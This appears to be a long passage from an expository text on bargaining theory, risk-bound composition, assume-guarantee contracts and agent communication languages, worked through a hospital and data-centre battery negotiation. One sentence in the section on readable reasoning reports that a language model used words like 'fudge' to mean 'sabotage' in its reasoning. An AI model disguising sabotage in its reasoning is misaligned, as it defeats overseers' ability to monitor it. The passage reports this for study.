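When the parties don't know each other's values, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that some losses are unavoidable. Their theorem covers one seller, one buyer and one object. The two values are independent, each could lie anywhere in a known range, and the ranges overlap. No procedure can then meet all of these conditions:

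- Honesty is each side's best policy if the other is honest.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider pays a subsidy.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more.

The theorem also covers haggling, because a program could ask both sides for their values, work out how each would have haggled, and impose the result they would have reached. If either side could gain by lying to the program, its original haggling strategy couldn't have been its best one.

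Suppose the buyer and seller of the bicycle could each value it at anything from £0 to £100, with equal probability. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the best possible procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least £25. In one such procedure, both sides name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, the bicycle sells for the amount halfway between the two. Our seller, whose limit is £75, would ask £75. Our buyer, whose limit is £95, would offer £71.67, so they would not trade and would lose the £20 they could have shared.

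Across all possible values, this procedure still captures 84% of the available gains. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best procedure captures at least half of the gains for every distribution of values, and that no higher guarantee holds for all of them. *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets* (Liu, Qin and Wang, 2026) extends the guarantee to markets with many buyers and sellers. If each side has only two possible values, the guarantee rises to eight-ninths.

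Simple procedures also do reasonably well. One is to toss a coin to decide who makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, which secures at least half of what the best procedure would, according to *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026). Another is to fix the price in advance and let each side say yes or no. This removes any reason to lie but loses trades that would have needed a different price. *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017) shows that the impossibility returns when there are several units or several kinds of goods, even if the goal is only to make the trades that both sides want at those prices.

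The theorem doesn't apply directly to H and D, who have several possible deals and exchange no money, but they face the same temptation to exaggerate. The best remedy is to check the claims that can be verified. A supplier's quotation can support the hospital's claim about backup power, but the hospital's preference for a night job is much harder to verify.

### More than two parties

Pairwise bargaining can get stuck in a larger group. Endriss describes three agents in a circle, each holding one item. Each agent likes its left neighbour's item best, its own second and its right neighbour's least. Any swap between two of them would give one agent its least favourite item, so that agent refuses. If all three pass their items to the right at the same time, each gets its favourite.

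What counts as a concession is also less clear. Endriss lists seven definitions, including a proposal that is better for every other agent, one that is better for at least one of them, and one that raises the product of their utilities. If a proposal only has to be better for one other agent, the talks may never end, because a proposer can keep alternating between two deals that different opponents prefer.

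The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule can be inefficient with three parties. *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (2018) gives a case in which the rule assigns each party half of its best possible gain, although one party could have received its full gain without reducing the others' gains. The lexicographic maxmin rule avoids this by raising the lowest gain as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. With three or more parties, no rule can be all three of efficient, symmetric and monotonic.

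Some members of a group may also do better by leaving. If two of three parties could gain a total of 60 points by working without the third, they have no reason to accept a three-way deal that gives the two of them a total of 50. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) discusses requiring a solution to be coalitionally stable, which means that no subgroup has a reason to break away.

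When several parties compete for the same thing, an auction is often better than bargaining. Suppose three data centres want the part of the battery that the hospital doesn't need, and they bid £300, £240 and £150. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, £240. The hospital doesn't have to estimate anyone's utility, and no bidder gains by lying. With only one bidder, there is no competing bid to set the price, so the parties have to bargain.

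Auctions favour bidders with more money. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests giving every user's agent the same amount of a virtual currency to spend on shared resources, such as computing power. Even then, a more capable agent might spend its budget better.

### Unequal starting points

When money can change hands and both sides value it equally, the Nash rule gives them equal profits. The bicycle therefore sells for £85, and each side gains £10. If a shop offers the buyer the same bicycle for £90, the price falls to £82.50. The buyer's total gain rises to £12.50 and the seller's falls to £7.50, even though the buyer never goes to the shop.

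The same thing can happen to the hospital if the data centre buys generators that raise its value for no deal from 20 to 35. The egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules then select 40N instead of 80E, and the hospital's gain falls from 40 to 20. Both rules measure gains from each side's value for no deal, so they preserve the advantage of the side that starts out stronger.

Nobody will sign a deal worth less than their alternative, so a rule that ignores alternatives will produce deals that people reject. This is a reason to guarantee each side at least the value of its alternative, but not a reason to give the side with the better alternative more of what is left. Rewarding better alternatives also encourages parties to spend money on them purely to improve their bargaining position.

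Kıbrıs notes the broader criticism that these rules treat two negotiations as identical whenever their utilities are the same. A hospital might have poor backup power because it neglected its generators or because it spent the money on an emergency ward. People may think the reason matters to a fair deal, but the table doesn't include it.

A designer can keep each side's right to walk away while measuring gains from a different baseline. H and D could agree to measure from 20 for both sides, even after the data centre buys its generators. The egalitarian rule would still select 80E, which the data centre values at 50, above its real alternative of 35. Once it owned the generators, the data centre would have little reason to agree to that baseline, so the parties should settle it before either knows how strong its position will be.

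## Combining separate agreements into one plan

The Nash rule gave H and D the deal 40N, which carries a 0.0009 chance that the hospital loses power, just inside its limit of 0.001. Suppose the hospital has also hired a firm to cool its wards that night, and engineers estimate a 0.0002 chance that the firm's chillers trip the hospital's supply. Each agreement is within the limit on its own, but their risks add up to 0.0011, which exceeds it.

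| Deal | Battery risk | Risk with cooling | Within the bound? | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40N | 0.0009 | 0.0011 | No | 1,300 |
| 60N | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | Yes | 1,000 |
| 80E | 0.0008 | 0.0010 | Yes | 1,200 |
| 80N | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | Yes | 0 |

With 40N gone, the Nash rule selects 80E. The data centre loses 35 points because of a contract it had no part in, and the hospital gains 20.

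The order of signing can matter as well. If the hospital had signed 40N first, it would have had only 0.0001 of risk left under its limit, and H would have had to turn the cooling firm away instead. 80E with cooling uses up the whole limit, so the hospital couldn't then sign a third agreement that carried any risk.

### When risks add up

Adding the two figures relies on a rule called the union bound, or Boole's inequality. If F₁ is an interruption caused by the battery deal and F₂ one caused by the chillers, then

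P(F₁ or F₂) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂).

The sum is never too low, whether or not the failures are related, but it can be too high because it counts twice any night when both failures would happen.

If the failures are independent, the exact risk is 1 − 0.9991 × 0.9998 = 0.00109982, which is still over the limit. Independence barely lowers the total here because two rare, unrelated failures almost never fall on the same night. It makes more difference when the risks are large. For example, two independent risks of 30% give a combined risk of 51%, compared with 60% if they are added. Independence helps most when both failures must happen to cause harm. If either of two generators can keep a ward running, and each fails independently on 1 night in 100, the ward loses power on 1 night in 10,000.

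40N could still be acceptable if the two risks overlapped enough. If half of the chiller failures came on nights when the battery deal would have cut the power anyway, the total would be 0.0009 + 0.0002 − 0.0001 = 0.0010. Heatwaves could create this overlap by causing both the chiller failures and the power cuts, but the hospital would need evidence before relying on it.

The union bound also requires each probability to be correct for a night when both agreements are in force. The tunnel operator's two promises did not meet this condition, because each promise's risk was low only if the other pump was running.

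### Stating what a promise depends on

The remedy is to write such assumptions down. In an assume-guarantee contract, each party states what it assumes about everything outside its control and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018) gives a general theory of these contracts, which engineers use to design systems from parts made by different suppliers. The hospital's two agreements might look like this.

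| Agreement | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Battery (40N) | The hospital draws at most 300 kW | Chance of an interruption at most 0.0009 |
| Cooling | The temperature outside stays below 30°C | Chillers draw at most 50 kW; chance of tripping the supply at most 0.0002 |

Formally, an assumption A and a guarantee G are each a set of possible courses of events. By convention, G also includes every course of events in which A fails, because the party then owes nothing. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the rule for composing two contracts in this form:

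G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ not (G₁ ∩ G₂)

The combined contract guarantees everything the two parties guarantee. The formula for A requires outsiders to supply only what must be added to those guarantees to make both parties' assumptions true. The cooling firm has promised that its chillers will draw at most 50 kW, so the 300 kW assumption reduces to the assumption that the rest of the hospital draws at most 250 kW. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that does this calculation for assumptions and guarantees written as linear inequalities.

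H can also use composition to work out what to ask for. Given a requirement for the whole and a contract for one part, the quotient operation gives the contract that the missing part must meet. Here the risk limit for the whole plan is 0.001 and the battery deal uses 0.0009 of it, which leaves 0.0001 for the cooling, half of what the firm's chillers need.

A second rule, refinement, covers substitutions. One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less:

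A₂ ⊇ A₁ and G₂ ⊆ G₁.

If another firm offers chillers that draw at most 40 kW under the same weather condition and with the same risk, the hospital can switch to that firm without renegotiating the battery deal. A firm that promises 40 kW only below 25°C is not a substitute, because its promise doesn't cover a 28°C night.

### Promises that depend on each other

Suppose the battery agreement also includes a promise to keep the voltage steady as long as the chillers draw at most 50 kW. The cooling firm promises to stay within that limit as long as the voltage is steady, because its motors draw more when the voltage sags. Each promise depends on what the other party promises, so if the voltage sags and the chillers exceed 50 kW in the same minute, both conditions have failed and neither party is in breach. Together, the promises guarantee only that the two conditions both hold or both fail.

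One solution is to reason forward in time, as *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) does for a pair of controllers. D promises a steady voltage for the next minute if the chillers have stayed under 50 kW up to now, and the cooling firm makes the matching promise. If both conditions hold at 7 p.m., neither party can be the first to fail, so both conditions continue to hold through the night. Each party must be able to keep its promise for a minute without the other's help, so here the battery must be able to withstand a short surge.

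This argument doesn't work for promises that something will happen eventually. If D promises to pay once H has signed, and H promises to sign once D has paid, both can wait forever without breaking their promises. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) reviews proof rules for such cases, some of which forbid circular dependencies. In a negotiation, the simplest fix is for one party to promise unconditionally to go first.

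Pacti does not combine two contracts when each one's assumptions depend on the other's outputs. The method in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) allows such circular dependencies but checks all the promises together. In the paper's smallest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1. A rule that keeps each agent safe whatever the other does must forbid each of them from choosing 1. If the second agent promises always to choose 0, the first is free to choose 1.

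To certify a set of promises, their program looks for a region of states in which every agent has at least one permitted action, and no combination of permitted actions breaks a promise or leaves the region. If the agents start inside it, they can act without consulting each other. In three of the six simulated tasks, the safety rule could not be split into separate limits for each agent without such promises. In one of these, two agents hold doors open while a third runs through, and the runner can enter safely only because the others have promised not to leave.

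### Paying for someone else's safety

D can also get 40N back by offering to buy starting gear that halves the chillers' risk to 0.0001. The total risk for 40N is then 0.0010, which meets the bound, so the Nash rule selects 40N again. Compared with 80E, D gains 85 − 50 = 35 points and H loses 60 − 40 = 20.

The hospital is worse off even though its cooling has become safer. Its total risk is 0.0010 either way, because D's deal offsets the entire safety improvement that D paid for. H therefore has a reason to refuse the new gear unless D also compensates it.

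Whether D can compensate H and still come out ahead depends on what a point is worth to each of them, as well as on 35 being more than 20. Suppose a point is worth £10 to each and the gear costs £100. D gains £350 and H loses £200, so D has £50 left after buying the gear and compensating H. If a point is worth £20 to H but still £10 to D, H loses £400, which is more than D gains.

*Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2009) turns this kind of exchange into a planning method. In one example, a water tanker fights a forest fire while a second aircraft watches the flames. The user allows a 0.1% chance of losing either aircraft. Both work better when they fly low, which is dangerous, but the tanker gains more from it. The best plan therefore gives the tanker most of the risk and keeps the other aircraft high.

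The method uses the union bound to split the total limit S into a share Δᵢ for each agent, with the shares adding up to no more than S. A program announces a price p for risk, and each agent picks the share that minimises

its own cost at that share + p × Δᵢ.

The program raises the price when the agents together ask for more than S and lowers it when they ask for less. The price is used only in the calculation, and nobody pays it. Each agent has to reveal only how much risk it wants at each price, not how it plans. In simulations with eight agents, this method took 37.5 seconds on average, compared with 318.5 seconds for a single program planning for all of them.

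We can try the method on the battery and the cooling. We count risk in units of 0.0001, and the hospital has ten units. 40N needs nine units and is worth £650 more to D than no deal, so D asks for nine at any price up to £72 per unit and none above that. The cooling firm asks for two units, or for one if a unit costs more than the starting gear. If the gear costs £50, any price between £50 and £72 works, because D asks for nine units and the firm asks for one, which together make ten.

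If the gear costs £100, no price balances supply and demand. Below £72 the two ask for eleven units, and just above £72 they ask for only two. The gear is still worth buying at £100 for D, because D gains £350 from having 40N instead of 80E. Ono and Williams's method is guaranteed to find a balancing price only if total demand changes smoothly with the price, but D's demand jumps because there are only a few deals to choose from. In such cases, a direct offer like D's can succeed even though the market fails.

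Ono and Williams also minimise the sum of all the agents' costs, so their method needs a common unit, as does the comparison of 35 and 20. They treat each agent's cost as depending only on its own share of the risk, so our small market leaves out the hospital's £200 loss, which depends on what D does with its share. They also assume that agents take the price as given, but with only two buyers, an agent could lower the price by asking for less than it wants.

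### A language for combining payments

If D is going to pay the hospital, the payment needs a notation too. Peyton Jones, Eber and Seward (2000), in *Composing contracts*, designed one for financial contracts, in which a writer builds every contract out of a handful of basic pieces called combinators. *Finance Combinators* lists them with their meanings, including these:

| Combinator | Meaning for the holder |
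|---|---|
| zero | No rights and no obligations |
| one k | Receive one unit of currency k |
| give c | Contract c with the two sides swapped |
| at t c | Contract c takes effect at time t |
| scale o c | Contract c multiplied by o |
| and c₁ c₂ | Both contracts |
| or c₁ c₂ | Your choice of the two |
| cond b c₁ c₂ | c₁ if b is true, otherwise c₂ |

Suppose D agrees to pay the hospital £200 at 7 p.m., and another £40,000 at 7 a.m. if the power was interrupted during the night. With the hospital as the holder, the contract is:

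```
(and (at 7pm (scale 200 (one GBP)))
     (at 7am (cond interrupted
                   (scale 40000 (one GBP))
                   (zero))))
```

The language is compositional in that Peyton Jones and colleagues give rules for calculating a contract's value from the values of its parts. Ignoring interest and any allowance for risk, the first payment is worth £200 and the second is worth 0.0010 × £40,000 = £40, so the whole contract is worth £240 to the hospital and costs D the same. After also paying £100 for the gear, D keeps £10 of its £350.

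Contracts can be nested inside other contracts to any depth. *How to write a financial contract*, by Peyton Jones and Eber, opens with a contract that lets its holder choose in June between two options. The first is to borrow $100 for about a year and repay $105. The second is to wait until December and then choose between repaying $106 after one year and $112 after two. A program that can value loans and choices between contracts can value this one without a special rule for it. *Marlowe*, by Lamela Seijas and Thompson, adapts the approach to contracts that run on a blockchain.

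Adding up values in this way works only if the payer can pay. If D signs the same contract with five hospitals and one power cut hits them all, D owes £200,000 at once. The compensation also doesn't count towards the hospital's risk bound, because receiving £40,000 in the morning doesn't reduce the risk during the night.

### What players want

A combinator describes what the parties owe each other, but not what they will choose to do. Open games are an attempt to model those choices compositionally too. Game theorists normally analyse a game as a whole, but *Compositional Game Theory* (Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, 2016) builds large games by joining small ones, in sequence or side by side.

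An open game has a set of strategies and three functions. The play function turns an observation into a move. The coplay function passes value back to whoever moved earlier. The best-response function gives the best replies for each context, which consists of what has happened so far and what each move would lead to.

A bicycle seller who won't accept less than £75 can ask £85 or £90. Her part of the game doesn't determine which price is better, because that depends on how the buyer responds. If we attach a buyer who will pay up to £88, asking £85 gains her £10 and asking £90 gains nothing, so £85 is the best response. If the buyer will pay up to £95, £90 is best and gains her £15.

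Ghani and colleagues show that games built this way can have the same Nash equilibria as the usual versions written in one piece. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. It is different from Nash's bargaining rule. *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023) notes that later work extended open games to players with private information, which most negotiations involve.

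Combining games requires each game's complete list of best responses in every context, because the games' equilibria alone don't determine the equilibria of the combined game. Ghani and colleagues illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so they end up with 1 each, although a single player making both choices would cooperate. When copies of the game are joined so that the same two players meet repeatedly, cooperation can become an equilibrium, although it isn't one in any single copy.

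Safety guarantees are easier to combine than preferences because they are limits. If the engineers overstate the risk of the chillers, the total is still a valid upper limit, and the hospital loses only some freedom. With preferences, neither a high nor a low estimate is safe, because one deal can raise or lower the value of another. Suppose the cooling firm makes ice in the afternoon, so that the hospital uses less power in the evening. A night job might then be worth 5 points to the hospital instead of 20, so 40N would be worth only 25, and the Nash rule would stay with 80E even if D bought the starting gear. The table of utilities that H brought to the negotiation would become inaccurate once its principal signed the cooling deal.

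Incentives are even harder to handle, because an agent can choose one deal for its effect on another. The hospital gained 20 points when the cooling contract ruled out 40N. If H foresees this, it has a reason to prefer the riskier chillers even when safer ones cost the same. Both contracts would be honest and the total risk would be within the bound, so they would pass a check that covers only safety. Before bargaining starts, D could ask how much of the hospital's risk limit is already used, and by what.

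### Trials with AI agents

Researchers have begun to apply assume-guarantee contracts to agents built on language models, mostly one agent at a time. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) check each action an agent takes through its software tools against contracts in temporal logic. For example, a contract may assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and guarantee that the agent gives refunds only within the authorised limit. If a refund goes wrong, the record shows whether the agent broke its guarantee or the service failed to supply a valid authorisation. On four benchmarks, the method was competitive with using another language model as the judge, and it was far faster when checking actions live. Xiao and colleagues describe it as a first step towards composing contracts between agents.

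*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) covers composition in more depth. An agent must attach a mathematical proof to each action, and a program carries out the action only if the proof shows that the action complies with the contract. Developers prove properties of reusable modules once, such as one for payments and one for bookings. They can then use the modules together without new proofs for every pair, provided that running one never causes a change that the other's proof ruled out. For example, a merchant may charge for an earlier purchase while the agent is booking a hotel, so the payment module has to allow for charges that arrive when it is idle.

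Ciliberto and colleagues also show that the wording of a record can determine whether it stays true. Suppose an agent keeps a register of completed purchases. If the hotel later cancels a booking, an entry meaning that the hotel confirmed it is still true, but an entry meaning that the hotel is holding the room becomes false, even though nobody has changed the register. They checked the mathematics of the design by computer, but the paper covers only one agent under one contract.

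Adalat and colleagues combine promises between several agents, but the agents are small programs that learn in simulated worlds and share a single reward. None of these agents has a principal who would profit from breaking a promise. Nobody seems to have published a trial of open games with language-model agents.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no general method for verifying an arbitrary group of agents from the properties of its members. It lists contracts between language-model agents as an open challenge, partly because the agents' outputs vary between runs. Ammann says one goal of ARIA's programme, which is due to end in late 2027, is a library of results on what can safely be combined.

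A principal with a few agreements doesn't have to wait for these methods. The hospital can keep one register of every agreement its agents have signed, the assumptions behind each promise, and the share of the risk limit each promise uses. It can require a program to check each new agreement against the register before an agent signs it. To check the risk of the battery and cooling agreements, the program only has to add their two shares.

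## Giving messages a checkable meaning

A program must identify which messages made a new agreement before it can check the agreement against the hospital's register, but ordinary prose doesn't mark those messages. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since about 1990, starting from a philosophical theory of ordinary speech.

### Speech as action

In lectures published in 1962, the philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people often speak to do something, such as place a bet or name a ship, rather than to describe the world. He called sentences used this way performatives, and he came to see all speech as a kind of action. In a 1969 book, John Searle developed this into a theory of speech acts, which separates what a speaker does with a sentence from the sentence's content. "You will leave the battery alone", "Will you leave the battery alone?" and "Leave the battery alone!"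 have the same content, but the first is a prediction, the second a question and the third an order. Searle also listed conditions for each act. A sincere promise, for example, requires the speaker to intend to keep it.

KQML, the agent language with the "ask-one" and "tell" messages, applied this separation to software. Labrou and Finin's *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages* traces KQML to the Knowledge Sharing Effort, which US government agencies began funding around 1990. The project aimed to let expert systems and databases built by different groups exchange knowledge. In KQML, agents called facilitators keep a directory of services and match questions to agents that can answer them.

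At first KQML's message types had only informal descriptions, which critics saw as a weakness. Labrou and Finin later wrote formal conditions for them, under which an agent may "tell" another agent something only if the sender believes it and knows that the other wants to know. An agent that noticed smoke in the battery room couldn't volunteer the news, so Labrou and Finin suggested adding another type, "proactive-tell".

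The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, then tried to settle such questions with a standard. Its language, FIPA ACL, looks almost identical to KQML, but its messages have different formal meanings. These meanings developed from work at France Télécom on ARTIMIS, which *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals* describes as technology for telephone and internet services that cooperate with human users.

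### One offer, field by field

With the cooling contract in place, the Nash rule selected 80E. D could propose that deal in FIPA's language like this, with the times and names simplified:

```
(propose
  :sender (agent-identifier :name D)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name H))
  :content
    "((action (agent-identifier :name D) (keep-to 80E))
      (accepted-by 18:00))"
  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology battery-sharing
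  :protocol alternating-offers
  :conversation-id D-battery-17
  :reply-with offer-3
  :reply-by 18:00)
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| propose | The message type: D offers to do something on a stated condition |
| sender, receiver | The message goes from D to H (the receiver can also be a group) |
| content | D will keep to 80E if H accepts by 6 p.m. |
| language | The content is in SL, a logical language that FIPA developed |
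| ontology | The vocabulary that defines "keep-to" and "80E" |
| protocol | The rules on whose turn it is |
| conversation-id | A unique label that separates this negotiation from D's others |
| reply-with | A label for this message, which H quotes in its answer |
| reply-by | The latest time at which D would like an answer |

The vocabulary would define keeping to 80E as taking at most 20% of the battery's full capacity between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m., with the computing job allowed in the evening.

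FIPA (2002) provides 13 fields, and only the message type is compulsory. The three fields D left out identify the message being answered, redirect replies to another agent, and describe how the content is encoded. The reply-by field records only when D would like an answer, so an offer that expires at 6 p.m. has to state this in its content, as D's does.

### Defining messages by belief

FIPA's library has 22 message types, and it defines them by what the sender believes and intends. FIPA (2002) gives these conditions for "inform", where agent i tells agent j that a statement φ is true:

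FP: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

RE: Bⱼφ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| FP | Feasibility preconditions, which must hold before i may send the message |
| RE | Rational effect, the result i can hope for |
| Bᵢφ | i believes φ |
| Bifⱼφ | j believes either φ or its opposite |
| Uifⱼφ | j is unsure about φ but leans one way |
| ¬, ∧, ∨ | Not, and, or |

Suppose D wants to inform H that the battery's meter passed an inspection this morning. D must believe that it passed, and must not think that H already has a view on whether it did. D hopes the effect will be that H believes it too. H may distrust D and remain unconvinced, but Labrou and Finin note that this doesn't affect compliance, which depends only on the preconditions.

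Definitions of this kind help explain why an agent speaks. D wants H to accept 80E, but H hesitates because it doubts the meter. H would stop hesitating if it believed the meter had passed, and the effect of "inform" is to produce that belief, so D sends the message. A program can plan messages this way just as it plans physical actions.

FIPA builds its other types from a few basic ones. "Propose" is a kind of "inform":

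propose(act, φ) = inform(Iⱼ Done(act, φ) ⇒ Iᵢ Done(act, φ))

Here I means "intends", and Done(act, φ) means that the act takes place once condition φ holds. By proposing 80E, D informs H that if H wants D to keep to 80E, D will intend to do so. The offer is therefore a report about D's intentions. If D is sincere at 4 p.m. but changes its mind at 9 p.m. and drains the battery, it has broken no condition in this definition.

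The conditions also exclude some ordinary moves in negotiation. When talks end, H may want to write "So we're agreed on 80E" for the record. H can't use "inform", because it believes D already knows this, and it can't use "confirm", because that is for a receiver who is unsure. Opening bids are also difficult, because an agent may bid one price while being prepared to accept another. FIPA notes this problem and leaves it to a future extension. It also puts insincere agents outside the standard's scope.

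The most serious objection is that nobody outside D can check whether D complied. If the meter failed its inspection, the inspector's report shows that D's statement was false, but FIPA's condition concerns what D believed, and D might have misread the report. FIPA itself says it has not solved the problem of testing whether an agent conforms to its definitions. Michael Wooldridge and Munindar Singh both made this objection in the late 1990s. Even access to D's code might not show whether D complied. Frank Dignum points out, in the collection of position statements by Chopra and colleagues, that different agent platforms define beliefs and intentions differently, so two agents with the same stored beliefs may behave differently.

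### Defining messages by commitment

The nine contributors to that collection, including Singh and Dignum, disagree on much, but they agree that meaning in open systems, where agents have different owners, has to rest on social facts rather than mental ones. They also agree that FIPA's definitions are unsuitable for such systems and that commitments are an important part of the alternative.

A commitment has the form C(debtor, creditor, condition, result). D's offer becomes:

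C(D, H, H accepts 80E by 6 p.m., D takes at most 20% of the battery's capacity between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m.)

We can follow it through the night.

| Event | Effect on the commitment |
|---|---|
| 4 p.m.: D sends the offer | Created, but D doesn't yet owe the result |
| 5 p.m.: H accepts | The condition is met, so D now owes the result |
| 7 a.m.: the meter shows that D took 17% | Discharged |

The night could also go differently.

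| Event | Effect on the commitment |
|---|---|
| 6 p.m. passes without an answer | Lapses, with nobody in breach |
| 9 p.m.: H tells D that the hospital no longer needs the reserve | Released, so D may take more |
| 11 p.m.: D's total passes 20% without a release | Violated |

An auditor can use the messages and the meter readings to tell which of these happened. Only H can release D, because H is the creditor. By accepting, H also commits to D that it will take no more than its 80%. If the parties allow it, D could delegate its commitment to another data centre, or H could assign the benefit to another hospital.

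Both sides must work from the same record, but their records can differ when messages cross. If D withdraws its offer just as H accepts it, H's log will show a commitment that is missing from D's. Chopra and colleagues report work on commitment rules that avoid such mismatches, but many approaches assume that messages never cross.

Statements of fact are harder to treat as commitments than promises are. Singh counts them as a second kind of commitment, in which the sender vouches for a claim instead of promising to do something. Under this rule, D is responsible for its statement about the meter even if it made an honest mistake. Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis object that a statement ought to be true only in the sense that meat ought to be ready after 90 minutes in the oven. The statement is supposed to be a reliable sign, but nobody has taken on an obligation. They may be right about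 language in general, but H and D can still adopt the stricter rule. A seller who guarantees that a car has had one owner is responsible if it has had two, whatever the seller believed.

### The case for beliefs and intentions

Commitments don't explain why an agent sends a message or which message it should choose. Jamal Bentahar, another contributor, argues that beliefs and intentions still matter for those decisions. D needs some model of what H believes to work out that news of the inspection would persuade H.

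Dignum adds that moving to commitments only shifts the problem, because a record that D owes H something doesn't determine what D will do. Agents would still need an institution that makes them take their commitments seriously. Amit Chopra replies that commitments are meant only to show who has failed to comply. An agent's designer decides how it behaves, and a failure has to be identified before anyone can sanction it. This seems a good answer for an auditor, but H still has to predict D's behaviour before signing.

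The mental account also worked in the setting it came from. In a telephone service, one company builds the agent and wants it to help the caller, so it is reasonable to assume the agent is sincere. *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals* argues that ARTIMIS could hold flexible conversations because it reasoned about communication instead of following a script. The system's designers could also add a service without specifying how it related to all the others. Someone who controls both the agent and its code can check its beliefs, but H and D's principals don't have that control over each other.

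Belief and intention can matter even between strangers. To distinguish fraud from an honest mistake, a court uses letters, records and conduct to work out what the speaker knew. But it usually does this to decide on blame, after establishing what the parties said and whether it was true.

### Agents whose reasoning people can read

Many language models write out some of their reasoning before they answer. If D's reasoning contains the line "the meter failed, but H won't check", an investigator has much better evidence of a lie than Wooldridge or Singh could have expected from a program. Such evidence weakens but doesn't remove the objection that an agent's mind can't be inspected.

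One difficulty is deciding what counts as a language model's belief. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, compare language models with older systems that kept explicit facts in a knowledge base. Telling such a system a new fact updated the knowledge base, where a developer could look it up. If a user tells a language model that Google has a new chief executive, the model can use this during the conversation, but its underlying knowledge stays the same, so the fact won't carry over to the next user's conversation. D might therefore treat the meter as sound in one conversation and as faulty in another. Developers can give an agent a separate memory and inspect what it has stored, though the model may still act on something else.

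The reasoning may also be hard to interpret. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that OpenAI's o3 model consistently used words such as "fudge" to mean "sabotage" in its reasoning. Even clear reasoning may leave out something that influenced the answer.

H also can't expect to see D's reasoning during the talks, because it may reveal the worst deal the data centre would accept. The data centre could keep the text sealed and hand it to an investigator after a dispute. It would then help to show whether D lied, as emails do in a fraud case, but D's obligations would still depend on the public messages. The hospital can read H's reasoning whenever it likes, so the mental account is more useful for supervising one's own agent than for judging someone else's.

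### Why these languages saw little use

By 1999 KQML had been in use for about eight years, but its implementations generally couldn't exchange messages with each other. Labrou and colleagues argued that it had not failed, since it had defined what an agent communication language was. They thought the implementations were incompatible mainly because research groups gained nothing by making their agents talk to anyone else's. No internet standards body had such languages on its agenda, and no major company had shown interest in them.

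Labrou and Finin also blame missing infrastructure. No service let a new agent register simply by sending a message, and every project wrote its own software for naming agents and finding services. KQML predated the web, and both languages developed largely separately from it. Their notation came from the programming language Lisp, and web developers had few tools for working with it. Labrou and Finin recommend switching to XML, a text format with ready-made software, and using the web's existing security methods.

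Singh gives a different reason: no small set of message types can have the same meaning everywhere. A price quote on a stock exchange gives the price of the last trade, but in a shop it is a firm offer. Developers often ignored the distinctions between types and sent everything as "tell" or "inform". Singh wants each community of users to define its own messages by the commitments they create, with shared rules for extending the definitions.

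In *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues (2025), most of them at the networking company Cisco, point to a problem with the content of messages. FIPA's formal vocabularies were cumbersome, and a message's ontology field only named the vocabulary it used. The language did not help agents with different vocabularies to reconcile them.

How programmers used FIPA's standard helps us weigh these reasons. JADE, a widely known toolkit for building agents, offers FIPA's message types but leaves out their formal meanings. Chopra and colleagues attribute this omission to the difficulty of implementing the meanings. The *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* describes an add-on that tries to restore them, using a store of beliefs and a planner. One of the add-on's checks prevents an agent from sending an "inform" whose content is an action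 instead of a statement. GAMA, a simulation platform, also uses FIPA's message types, and its *Using FIPA ACL* lists mailboxes for proposals, acceptances and cancellations.

Programmers evidently found the labels useful without the logic. Anyone could ignore the formal meanings, so those probably weren't what kept these languages off the web. Lack of demand is a more convincing explanation, because in 1999 few companies had agents that needed to bargain with strangers' agents. Singh's and Fleming's objections explain why the languages would have struggled even with demand.

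### The same word, used differently

Two parties can accept the same commitment but interpret its words differently. Suppose D promises H to pause its job on any "high-risk" night. H counts every night with a storm warning, while D counts only nights when the grid operator declares an emergency. The record would show who owed the promise to whom, but H and D would disagree about when it applied.

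The traditional remedy is an ontology, which Labrou and colleagues define as a set of terms with their definitions and the logical rules that relate them, usually arranged from general to specific. H and D's ontology might include the definition of "interruption" used in the hospital's risk bound, and a rule that the two parties' shares of the battery add up to 100%. The Knowledge Sharing Effort produced Ontolingua, a tool that let people in different places build an ontology together from a library of existing parts and check it for contradictions.

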